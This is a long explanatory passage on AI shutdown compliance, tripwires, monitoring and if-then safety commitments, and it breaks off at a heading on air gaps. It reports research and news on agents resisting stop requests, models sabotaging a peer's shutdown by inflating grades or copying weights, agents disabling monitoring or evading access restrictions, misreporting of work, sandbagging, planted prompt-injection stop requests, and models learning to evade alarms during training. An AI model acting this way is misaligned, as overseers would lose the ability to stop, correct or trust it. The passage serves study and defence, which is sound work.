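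*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests agents on seven routine tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually breaks the rules. In one task, an agent has to finish some analyses before the company retires the computer the agent runs on. It can ask for an extension or interfere with the shutdown controls. Other tasks tempt the agent to take another team's budget or use an account with more privileges. The researchers ran ten models three times on eight versions of each task, for a total of 1,680 runs.

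The agents took one of the shortcuts under study in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Google Gemini models account for 66.3% of these cases, which works out to about 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. These figures cover all seven tasks, so the rate for interfering with a shutdown alone could be higher or lower.

Blocking the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. This is somewhat at odds with the DeepMind finding, although the two teams measured different behaviour. The effect of the blocked path is more worrying for someone who has to stop an agent, because a shutdown in the middle of a task blocks every honest way of finishing it, unless the agent can ask for more time.

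### Stop requests in the middle of programming work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest and broadest evidence. Elliott Thornley, who proved the theorems about shutdown buttons, is a co-author. The method turns any record of an agent at work into a shutdown test. The researchers cut the record off at some point, insert a request to stop, and ask a model to continue from there. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse it. Before deciding, it can ask a separate program, the controller, to check whether the request comes from the trusted operator. If the model tries to carry on with the task instead, the test counts that as non-compliance.

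The records come from three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains faults in real software projects for an agent to repair, Terminal-Bench 2 contains tasks for an agent to carry out by typing commands, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions between software developers and coding agents. Biyani and colleagues took 50 tasks or sessions from each collection and inserted each of six requests at each of ten points. They did this with seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests.

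On average, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat, but rates differed widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3% in any setting. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench but 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, so good behaviour in one kind of work does not reliably predict good behaviour in another. xAI's Grok 4.6 stayed at or below 0.4% throughout, although Grok 4, from the same family, was the worst model in the maths experiment once it had an instruction to comply. The tests are too different to prove that xAI fixed the problem, but they show that a high rate in one generation need not persist into the next.

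The wording of the request also mattered here. On SWE-chat, Qwen ignored or put off 18.2% of the plainest requests, which told it only to stop now and not continue. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ignored or put off requests there most often when they cited an emergency elsewhere in the company, at a rate of 7.4%. In all three collections, models complied most often when they learned that the team that requested the work had cancelled it. That message removes the reason to continue without ordering the model to stop, and this seems to work better than an order that leaves the reason in place.

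Some agents hurried to finish when they were warned that they had used 95% of their budget, although the message told them to stop at once. Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% early in a session to 1.2% near the end, where more agents claimed that they had nearly finished.

Some agents asked the controller to check the request, learned that it was genuine, and still didn't stop. Such cases make up 60.8% of the failures on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench, or roughly 300 of the 63,000 tests (one in 200). These cases include the 18.5% of failures on SWE-chat in which the agent agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. That looks more like a slip than defiance, though the agent still kept running.

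In these tests a model only had to say that it was stopping. It had no switch to tamper with, and its answer did not end any program. The low rates therefore don't contradict the high ones in the maths experiment, where a model could interfere with the shutdown mechanism.

### Why a stop request needs a signature

Biyani and colleagues also ran their two benchmark collections without the signature check. The request then arrived as plain text, with nothing to show who had sent it. Non-compliance rose for every model on at least one benchmark. In a further test they planted a stop request in a file or a database result that the agent read during its work, where obeying is the mistake. The table gives the percentage of genuine requests that each model failed to obey, and the number of planted requests that it did obey:

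| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without | Planted requests obeyed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
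| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 obeyed every genuine request on Terminal-Bench with the check, but failed to obey almost a quarter of them without it. Its developer probably wants some of that caution, because agents read emails, web pages and files written by strangers. Attackers hide text in them that imitates an instruction from the operator, a technique called prompt injection. An agent that ignores an unsigned order in the middle of its work may be doing what its developer trained it to do.

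Without a signature, an agent has to guess who sent a stop request, and it may obey a stranger or ignore its own staff. Suppose that in a year staff send the office agent two genuine stop requests, and it also reads 32 supplier files with a stop request planted in them. At the rates in the table, an agent that behaved like Gemini 3.1 Pro would almost certainly obey the staff, but it would also stop about 26 times for planted requests. One that behaved like Qwen would never stop for a planted request, but it would ignore about one of the two requests from staff. Training a model to be more obedient or more suspicious reduces one error only by increasing the other. DeepSeek V4 Pro comes closest to avoiding both on Terminal-Bench, but it failed to obey 16% of the unsigned requests on SWE-bench.

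A digital signature removes the need to guess who sent a shutdown request. The operator signs the request with a secret key, and a program with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder sent it and that nobody has altered it since. Authentication is therefore as much a part of the shutdown mechanism as the button. Without it, any obedient agent could make the same error as the one that wiped its own files for a stranger using someone else's display name.

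The comparison probably overstates the effect of the signature itself. Biyani and colleagues' protocol also tells the agent that a trusted operator may stop it, lists the actions open to it, and attaches a reminder to each request. Any of these could improve compliance. In 77% of the failures without the protocol, the agent kept working without objecting, which may mean it gave the message little weight. Agents also have to use the check for it to help. When models called a request suspicious on Terminal-Bench, few had asked the controller to verify it, and most of these cases came from Qwen.

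Checking the signature on a shutdown command is more useful if the controller ends the harness itself once the signature is verified, instead of leaving the decision to the model. The model's cooperation still helps in reaching a safe state. The operator also has to keep the signing key available and secure, because someone on duty must be able to use it at night, and a thief who copied it could stop every agent that accepts it.

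### Models that protect other models

Companies increasingly have one agent supervise another, so an agent may have to carry out another agent's shutdown. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models in this position. According to Kahn, the scenarios take place at a fictional AI company, where the model has to grade another model's work or manage a server that holds the other model's weights. If it does the job faithfully, the other model will be shut down or deleted. Nobody asks it to prevent this. It only learns, for instance from company files, how well the two have worked together.

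All eight models interfered in some way. They inflated the other model's grades, disabled its shutdown process, copied its weights to another server, or followed the rules only when people seemed to be watching. They did this even when the files described the other model as uncooperative, and more often when the two had worked together well. In that case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown process in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97%.

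Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly. It refused to do work that would lead to the other model's shutdown, called it unethical, and argued that the model deserved an appeal. An open refusal is inconvenient, but the operator knows about it and can carry out the shutdown another way. When a model inflates a grade instead, the operator doesn't notice and so doesn't learn that a shutdown was due.

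The presence of another model also changed how some models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when it was alone and in 31% when it knew of a peer. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would lose a partner if Flash were shut down. The team also tried the weight-copying scenarios in two harnesses that companies use, and Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the weights. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, however, the same model complied with about 99% of signed requests to stop its own work. Accepting its own shutdown and carrying out another model's are evidently separate dispositions, so a developer has to test for both.

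A second team reached similar results in September 2026. Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff tested 17 models in groups of agents, according to the Financial Express. Agents sabotaged another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% in control experiments. The difference of about 30 percentage points is a better measure of the effect than the 38.3% figure, because some interference also occurred in the controls. Sabotage was more common when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents took part. Explicitly instructing agents not to interfere reduced sabotage but did not eliminate it.

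The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *ИИ иска право на самозащита* that AI agents were given the task of switching off another system. Some tried to change or delete files that the shutdown needed, and some discussed how to avoid setting off alerts. They wrote about a right to self-defence, and one described the shutdown as attempted murder. The researchers stress that this does not mean the models are conscious.

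The effect of reversibility suggests an easy precaution. If a company keeps a stopped agent's weights and working state, and its records say so clearly, other agents may have less reason to interfere with the shutdown. A more reliable precaution is to deny agents access to each other's shutdown process and stored weights. They then can't tamper with either, though they can still write dishonest reviews.

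### Unfinished work, harm to others, or survival

The experiments show that some models, in some settings, keep working after a stop request or interfere with a shutdown. This behavior alone doesn't show that the models have a drive to survive. Most of the evidence on single agents fits a simpler explanation, which is that training rewards models for finishing tasks and a shutdown gets in the way.

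Several results support the view that models resist shutdown to finish their tasks rather than to preserve themselves. Compliance was highest when the task had been cancelled, even though shutdown also ends a cancelled agent's run. The models Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested accepted being wiped and replaced once the instructions were clear. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, models' reasons for not stopping included that the task came first (12% to 26% of failures, depending on the collection), that the work was nearly done, and that the request looked suspicious. Models gave no reason for more than half of the failures on SWE-bench. The reasons they did give are weak evidence, since a model's account of its behaviour may not match what caused it.

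However, in early versions of the maths experiment, resistance rose substantially when the researchers warned models that they were the only copy and would never run again after the shutdown. Those models may have treated permanent shutdown as worse than temporary shutdown. But the warning also describes a stock situation in science fiction, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may continue the story in the usual way.

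Unfinished work explains much less about why models protected their peers, because protecting a peer meant doing the assigned task badly. Kahn reports that Dawn Song, who led Potter and colleagues' research, does not know the cause. The team's candidates include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, a concept of harm that safety training has stretched too far, and a genuine motive to preserve peers. Fortune (2026) quotes the team's suggestion of "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or something like solidarity among AI systems. An aversion to harm would extend to a human employee facing dismissal, whereas solidarity among AI systems would not. When researchers later put a human employee in the peer's place, the four models they tested protected the person about as readily as the AI. This favours the aversion to harm, or at least an explanation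 that is not specific to AI.

An operator who can't stop an agent has the same problem whatever the cause, but the remedies differ. Clearer instructions help if the model is confused, and a signature on the shutdown command helps if it doubts the command is genuine. A model that applies its concept of harm too broadly needs different training. If a model did have a settled preference for continuing to run, none of these remedies would be enough, and the arguments for why an agent might resist shutdown would apply directly.

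The tests so far could also miss such a preference. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* points out that the earlier studies of self-preservation looked only at reactions to an acute crisis and not at slower strategies such as hiding abilities or gathering resources. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their method would score an agent as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown. They also tested only goals that appeared in the task, and a model might have more reason to resist if it had acquired a harmful goal in training.

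### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from one that believes its actions are real, and this evaluation awareness can distort the results in either direction. The model might comply because it expects someone to be checking, which would make the measured rates of misbehaviour too low. Lynch and colleagues thought their figures might understate the problem for the related reason that their scenarios were artificial. The model might also play the part that a dramatic scenario, such as blackmail over an affair, seems to call for, which would make the rates too high.

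Biyani and colleagues measured how recognisable their own tests were by asking two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to estimate the probability that a session came from a test. Before the stop request, the estimates averaged 0.43 for the recorded developer sessions and 0.92 and 0.97 for the two benchmarks. Adding the stop request and the model's reply raised the average for the developer sessions to 0.79. The shutdown exchange is therefore a strong clue that a session is a test, even when the session began as real work.

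The score of 0.79 is less damaging than it looks, because the same judges gave real sessions from a separate collection an average of 0.81. They tend to suspect a test everywhere, and they found the developer sessions about as realistic as real ones. However, the tested model may notice different things from these outside judges, or notice the same things without acting on them.

The developer sessions therefore probably give the best estimate of how present models behave in use, at least for programming. Requests late in a session were harder to recognise than early ones (average score 0.74 against 0.85) because the judges had seen more real work by then. Since the method works on any recording, developers can keep replacing old sessions with new ones that no model has been trained on.

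## Tripwires: signals that trigger a stop

A tripwire is a decision, made in advance, to stop an AI system if a program or test detects a particular signal. *Tripwire*, an entry in the wiki of the AI safety forum LessWrong, defines it as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment in an advanced AI and shuts it down automatically. A misaligned system acts towards outcomes its developers or users don't want. This definition fits alarms on running systems, but AI companies also set tripwires for dangerous abilities, which a well-behaved model can have too.

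### The parts of a tripwire

A tripwire needs four parts. For the program that checks the office agent's payments, they might be:

- a signal, which is the account that each payment goes to
- a threshold, which is one payment to an account that isn't on the company's list
- a response, which is to withdraw the agent's access to the bank and cancel the waiting payments
- a rule for restarting, such as giving the access back once a manager has phoned the supplier and confirmed the account.

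Monitoring without a fixed response only informs people. For example, a clerk who reads an AI agent's log is only monitoring it, because she and her manager decide what happens next.

Some tripwires fall between an automatic stop and one left entirely to human judgment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for the most serious alerts, those that suggest a model has crossed a critical security boundary. Such an alert summons the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. People still make the decision, but the default is to pause when they are unsure. This is weaker than an automatic stop because tired or reluctant staff may not follow the rule.

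Companies can easily neglect the rule for restarting. A stopped service loses money every hour, so if nobody has written down what has to be true before it resumes, the company may restart it just to stop the losses. The alarm also has to be kept where the monitored system can't alter it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) supports this precaution, reporting in October that agents had weakened OpenAI's internal monitoring while carrying out tasks.

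### Behaviour and ability

Bostrom's tripwires are tests that developers run on a system without its knowledge, shutting it down if it crosses some boundary. According to *Superintelligence 13*, the tests could examine the system's behaviour, ability or content. He suggested combining them with honeypots, baits that only a misbehaving system would take.

OpenAI has used honeypots to compare two of its models, giving them extremely hard cybersecurity tasks and letting them see a way to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that protect the public version, tried to reach the bait in 56% of tests. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. That is a large improvement, though a less impressive one if Astra recognised the bait.

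Karnofsky (2024) uses "tripwire" differently in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. His tripwires are levels of ability that, once an AI reaches them, oblige its developer to add safeguards or wait. Bostrom's tripwires also include tests of ability, but they trigger a shutdown of the system rather than constrain the company.

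A behavioural tripwire has to work within seconds or minutes because it reacts to what a running system is doing. A capability tripwire reacts to what a model could do, perhaps months before anyone uses it that way. A model that has behaved perfectly in every test may still be dangerous, because a criminal could misuse it or steal its weights. The shutdown-seeking agents that Goldstein and Robinson propose would combine the two kinds of tripwire by switching themselves off when they gain a dangerous ability.

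### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an AI company runs a million agent sessions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its alarm stops 95% of the dangerous sessions and, by mistake, 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day the alarm produces

true stops = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false stops = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about 0.9% of the stops (roughly 1 in 106) are justified, even though the alarm is a good one that leaves 99.9% of harmless sessions alone. There are so many false stops because harmless sessions outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to 1. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, where the base rate is the share of all sessions that are dangerous.

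The company can try to build an alarm that makes fewer mistakes. If the alarm still catches 95% of dangerous sessions, the results are:

| Harmless sessions stopped by mistake | False stops a day | True stops a day | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

Even if an alarm wrongly flags only one harmless session in 100,000, about half of its alarms are false. Raising the threshold cuts false stops but usually lets more dangerous sessions through. If the strictest setting in the table caught only 60% of dangerous sessions, four a day would run to the end.

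The same alarm is more likely to be correct when danger is more common. If a faulty update made 1,000 of the million sessions dangerous, the original alarm would produce 950 true stops and about 1,000 false ones. A sudden rise in alarms is therefore better evidence of trouble than any single alarm, and it may justify stopping a whole model when one alarm justifies pausing only one session.

### Stopping automatically or asking a person

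Whether to stop sessions automatically depends on the cost of false stops and the harm that true stops prevent. In the example, the company makes about 105 false stops for each true one. If a false stop wastes $20 worth of work, a true stop has to prevent more than about $2,100 of harm on average to make automatic stopping worthwhile. True stops may well prevent that much harm when agents make payments, but are unlikely to when agents summarise articles.

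Human review avoids most of the waste but needs many people. If each case takes 10 minutes, about 1,010 alarms a day take 168 hours to review, which is the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts. More than 99% of the cases will be harmless, which makes it hard for reviewers to stay attentive. If sessions keep running while they await review, the dangerous ones may do their harm before anyone checks them.

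Pausing automatically and reviewing afterwards is often better than either. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra works this way for some customers. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. A task sent by another company's software through OpenAI's API stops instead, presumably because there may be nobody to ask. OpenAI admits that the checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

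Asking users spreads the thousand reviews over a thousand people, each of whom knows what they wanted the agent to do. But a user who has learned that alarms are nearly always false may approve everything, and a user who is misusing the agent certainly will. User review therefore suits cases where the user would bear the damage, such as an agent about to delete the user's files, but it protects outsiders poorly.

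Another remedy is to run several checks in sequence, so that only a few sessions reach the expensive ones. Suppose a second check examines every session that sets off the first alarm, and confirms 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. The company then makes 9 true stops and 10 false ones a day, but misses about one dangerous session a day instead of one every two days. A 1% error rate may be hard to achieve, though, because the harmless sessions that reach the second check are the ones that look most like dangerous ones.

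OpenAI described a system of this kind on 29 October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first layer uses detectors that need little computing power to look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms, because later layers can dismiss them. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, tool use and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a further automated investigation compares the agent's record with network logs before alerting a person. In August OpenAI estimated that its monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

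OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the first layer let through. This helps it find out what the detectors miss, but it reveals rare failures slowly and common ones much sooner. In the example, where the alarm misses one dangerous session every two days, the sample would include a missed session about every 40 days.

False alarms are much rarer when the signal has almost no innocent explanation. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). No training task has a good reason to access the internet, so nearly every alarm indicates a real fault, and a mistaken stop interrupts only the company's own research. An automatic stop is therefore far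 easier to justify during training than in a customer's session.

An early alarm also achieves little if the stop comes late. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours longer, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that the control sits in the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research project doesn't need to build its own off switch. The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, so the time people take to decide is now likely to be the longest part of the delay.

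### A long-running model, paused and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) shows how the company came to rely on alarms of this kind. It concerns an unreleased model that can work on one problem for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and OpenAI had given some of its staff monitored access to it.

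Earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one internal test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's chat system, but the test's own instructions asked participants to publish on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. The model followed the test's instructions, and after about an hour it got past the restrictions on outside access and published there. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this persistence because they were designed for models that worked for shorter periods.

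OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, which is not enough for an agent that takes thousands of actions. The office agent, for example, might add a new supplier, raise the limit for payments that need no approval, and pay the supplier just under the new limit. Its permissions might allow each step, but a manager would still want to know about the combination. An alarm can detect this only if it examines the full sequence of the agent's actions, called its trajectory.

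OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained it to remember them better. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done, and built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

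OpenAI checked the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

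These results are encouraging but limited. OpenAI gave no counts and assessed the severity itself. The rerun also used the failures that prompted the safeguards, so it provides little evidence of how well the safeguards would handle new kinds of misbehaviour.

The monitor on each session is a behavioural tripwire, but people decided to pause the whole model after seeing what had gone wrong. The account gives no threshold at which OpenAI would pause the model again. Such a decision can be right, but it depends on the company's willingness to give up a useful tool. One OpenAI employee pointed out that the company had taken down a well-loved system even though this set back its own research somewhat. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him on the blog thezvi, agrees that stopping was good news but worries that it counted as news. He thinks that learning from incidents can work if the developer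 looks for the underlying problem, but that a developer that keeps patching one symptom after another is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI's training on long instructions is meant to address a cause, while the monitor can only limit the damage from causes that remain.

### Training a model until the alarm stops

It is tempting to train a model on an alarm's output. If a developer penalises the model whenever the alarm sounds, the alarm will soon sound less often. The problem is that this can happen in two ways.

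Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 100 training tasks and the alarm detects 90 of them. The developer penalises the model for each alarm until only 9 remain. The model may now take only 10 shortcuts, of which the alarm still detects 90%, or it may still take 100, but in forms that the alarm detects only 9% of the time. The penalty is the same in both cases, so training does not favour the first over the second, and the developer cannot tell from the number of alarms whether the model has stopped taking most of the shortcuts or learned to evade the alarm.

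Choosing between models can have the same effect. A company that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that triggers the fewest alarms may pick the version whose misbehaviour is hardest to detect.

Developers can protect an alarm by keeping at least one detector out of training and using it only to measure the result. They can also periodically feed the alarm recordings of known misbehaviour to check that it still goes off. OpenAI treats the problem as part of the design, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has a section on monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to hide or evade. An alarm can also weaken from one model to the next, whatever the cause. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

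### If-then commitments

A capability tripwire is one part of what Karnofsky calls an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must first make sure that ordinary users can't easily get it to do so. The appeal is that developers don't have to slow down while the capability is still remote, but do have to prepare for it. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind by December 2024.

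Karnofsky proposes five criteria for choosing a tripwire:

- It corresponds to a plausible way in which the model could harm society.
- The safeguards are difficult or slow to build. If they were cheap, the developer could simply add them now.
- Without safeguards the damage could be enormous. He looks for a real possibility of more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion.
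- The description is precise enough to design a test around.
- A model might reach the level fairly soon.

The third criterion excludes many harms that sound serious. A model that is good at fraud might not qualify, because banks would probably improve their defences after the first cases. His six candidates include helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, greatly speeding up the discovery of software flaws, and automating research on AI itself.

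Tripwires depend heavily on tests, and most tests are far easier than the dangerous task, so they can rule out a dangerous capability but can't confirm one. A model that fails a written chemistry exam can't guide an amateur through a synthesis, but a model that passes may still be unable to. Once models pass all the easy tests, their developers no longer know whether the models can do the dangerous task.

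Karnofsky therefore wants each tripwire to have a limit evaluation, which is the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous ability, since the real world is harder than a test, but the developer would have no harder practical test to check. He argues that if a model passes, the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the ability and act accordingly.

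### How OpenAI's Critical threshold worked in practice

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels of this kind for several dangers. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, the level below.

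On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before from preliminary tests and expert opinion. It tightened security around the model, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Many of the paused tasks were still on hold on 18 August.

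The words "cannot rule out" meant that OpenAI did not need proof that Astra was dangerous before tightening its controls. Waiting for that proof would have left the model under weaker controls for 25 more days. The company's rule is close to Karnofsky's advice for a model that has outgrown its tests.

Confirming an ability takes longer than suspecting it, as the further tests show. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In sessions led by experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level.

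By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders of computer systems access later. It also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more firmly. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, the company also relies on monitoring and on stricter treatment of suspicious accounts.

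Two days later OpenAI began to release the model. Reaching the Critical level had made Astra's release conditional on safeguards, and OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough. This is how an if-then commitment is meant to work, since Karnofsky's version calls for delay only when the safeguards aren't ready. A tripwire of this kind doesn't necessarily halt a dangerous model, but reaching the level did have disruptive effects, including weeks of interrupted work.

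### The release that OpenAI cancelled

A few weeks later OpenAI did halt a model, though for a different reason. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking with the user.

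Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called the decision a trade-off. The new model was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task gets hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But it did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authority and reporting its work honestly. The long-running model had shown the same tension in July. Persistence is useful unless the obstacle is a restriction the agent should respect.

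The standard that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra has features of both kinds of tripwire. The signal was the model's behaviour, but it was observed in tests before release, and the response was a restriction on the developer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed in November that the company had held the model back. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

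Behavioural tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect them to behave better when tested. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Tests may therefore be more useful for comparing two models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor, than for predicting how often either will misbehave.

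### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on safety improvement plans and risk reports.

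One argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while an equally advanced but less careful one continues, the less careful company may introduce the dangerous ability just as soon. A company with a large lead can stop for a while without this happening.

A rule that a developer should pause only if it has a significant lead can fail when several companies follow it. Suppose two developers are level and both discover that their safeguards are inadequate. Neither has a significant lead, so neither pauses, although both might prefer that both did. If each promised to pause if the other also paused, they would avoid this result without either having to stop alone, but each would need a way to check what the other was doing.

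### Objections to capability tripwires

A threshold is useless if the test misses the ability. Testers may not find the best way to use a model, or may give it less time and fewer tools than a determined attacker would. The model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in tests without being detected, it succeeded. This shows that monitoring would not reliably reveal sandbagging. OpenAI stresses that the results come mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show that Astra sandbags on its own. The "cannot rule out" rule helps when results mildly understate an ability, because the company acts before the tests are conclusive, but it doesn't help if a model hides an ability so well that nobody suspects it.

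Companies can also move a threshold once they reach it. On 18 August, eleven days after its first warning about Astra, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, draws attention to the timing. OpenAI said the framework needed to cover training as well as deployment, and the new monitoring and security rules it announced that day were stricter than the old ones. It later applied the existing definition of Critical to Astra, so it did not escape the threshold by rewriting it, though a later revision could still allow that. Anthropic's change is better evidence for the objection, because it removed an obligation that had become burdensome.

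Even when a company keeps its word to stop, its competitors may carry on. For example, some safety experts fear that the design of Astra could lead the industry towards models whose reasoning people can't read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told OpenAI that even if it goes no further in this direction, "others might" (Fortune, 2026). He wants the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. His argument supports common thresholds over having none, since a company's written threshold gives the others something definite to copy.

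The main argument for voluntary thresholds is that outsiders can see when a company breaches them. Anthropic was able to withdraw its earlier promise, but because the promise was in writing, everyone could see the change and ask why. OpenAI's definition of Critical likewise let outsiders compare what the company found in August with what it did in September. They can't do this for GPT-6.1 Astra, because the reports of its cancellation describe the standard only in general terms. If OpenAI lowered that standard for a later model, outsiders might never know.

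The developer runs most of the tests and decides what to publish, so outsiders see a breach only if the company reports its results honestly. Outsiders also need some way to respond, such as buying from another company or passing a law, because a company that expects no reaction loses little by openly breaking its word. A voluntary commitment would be considerably stronger if the company published the threshold, the test results and its reasons for restarting, and stronger still if outside testers had access to the models.

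## Air gaps and sandboxes for testing AI systems

A capability tripwire depends on a test, and testing a dangerous ability can itself do damage. For example, testing whether a model can break into computers requires letting it try. Developers therefore put barriers between the system and anything it could harm.

### From a sandbox to an air gap

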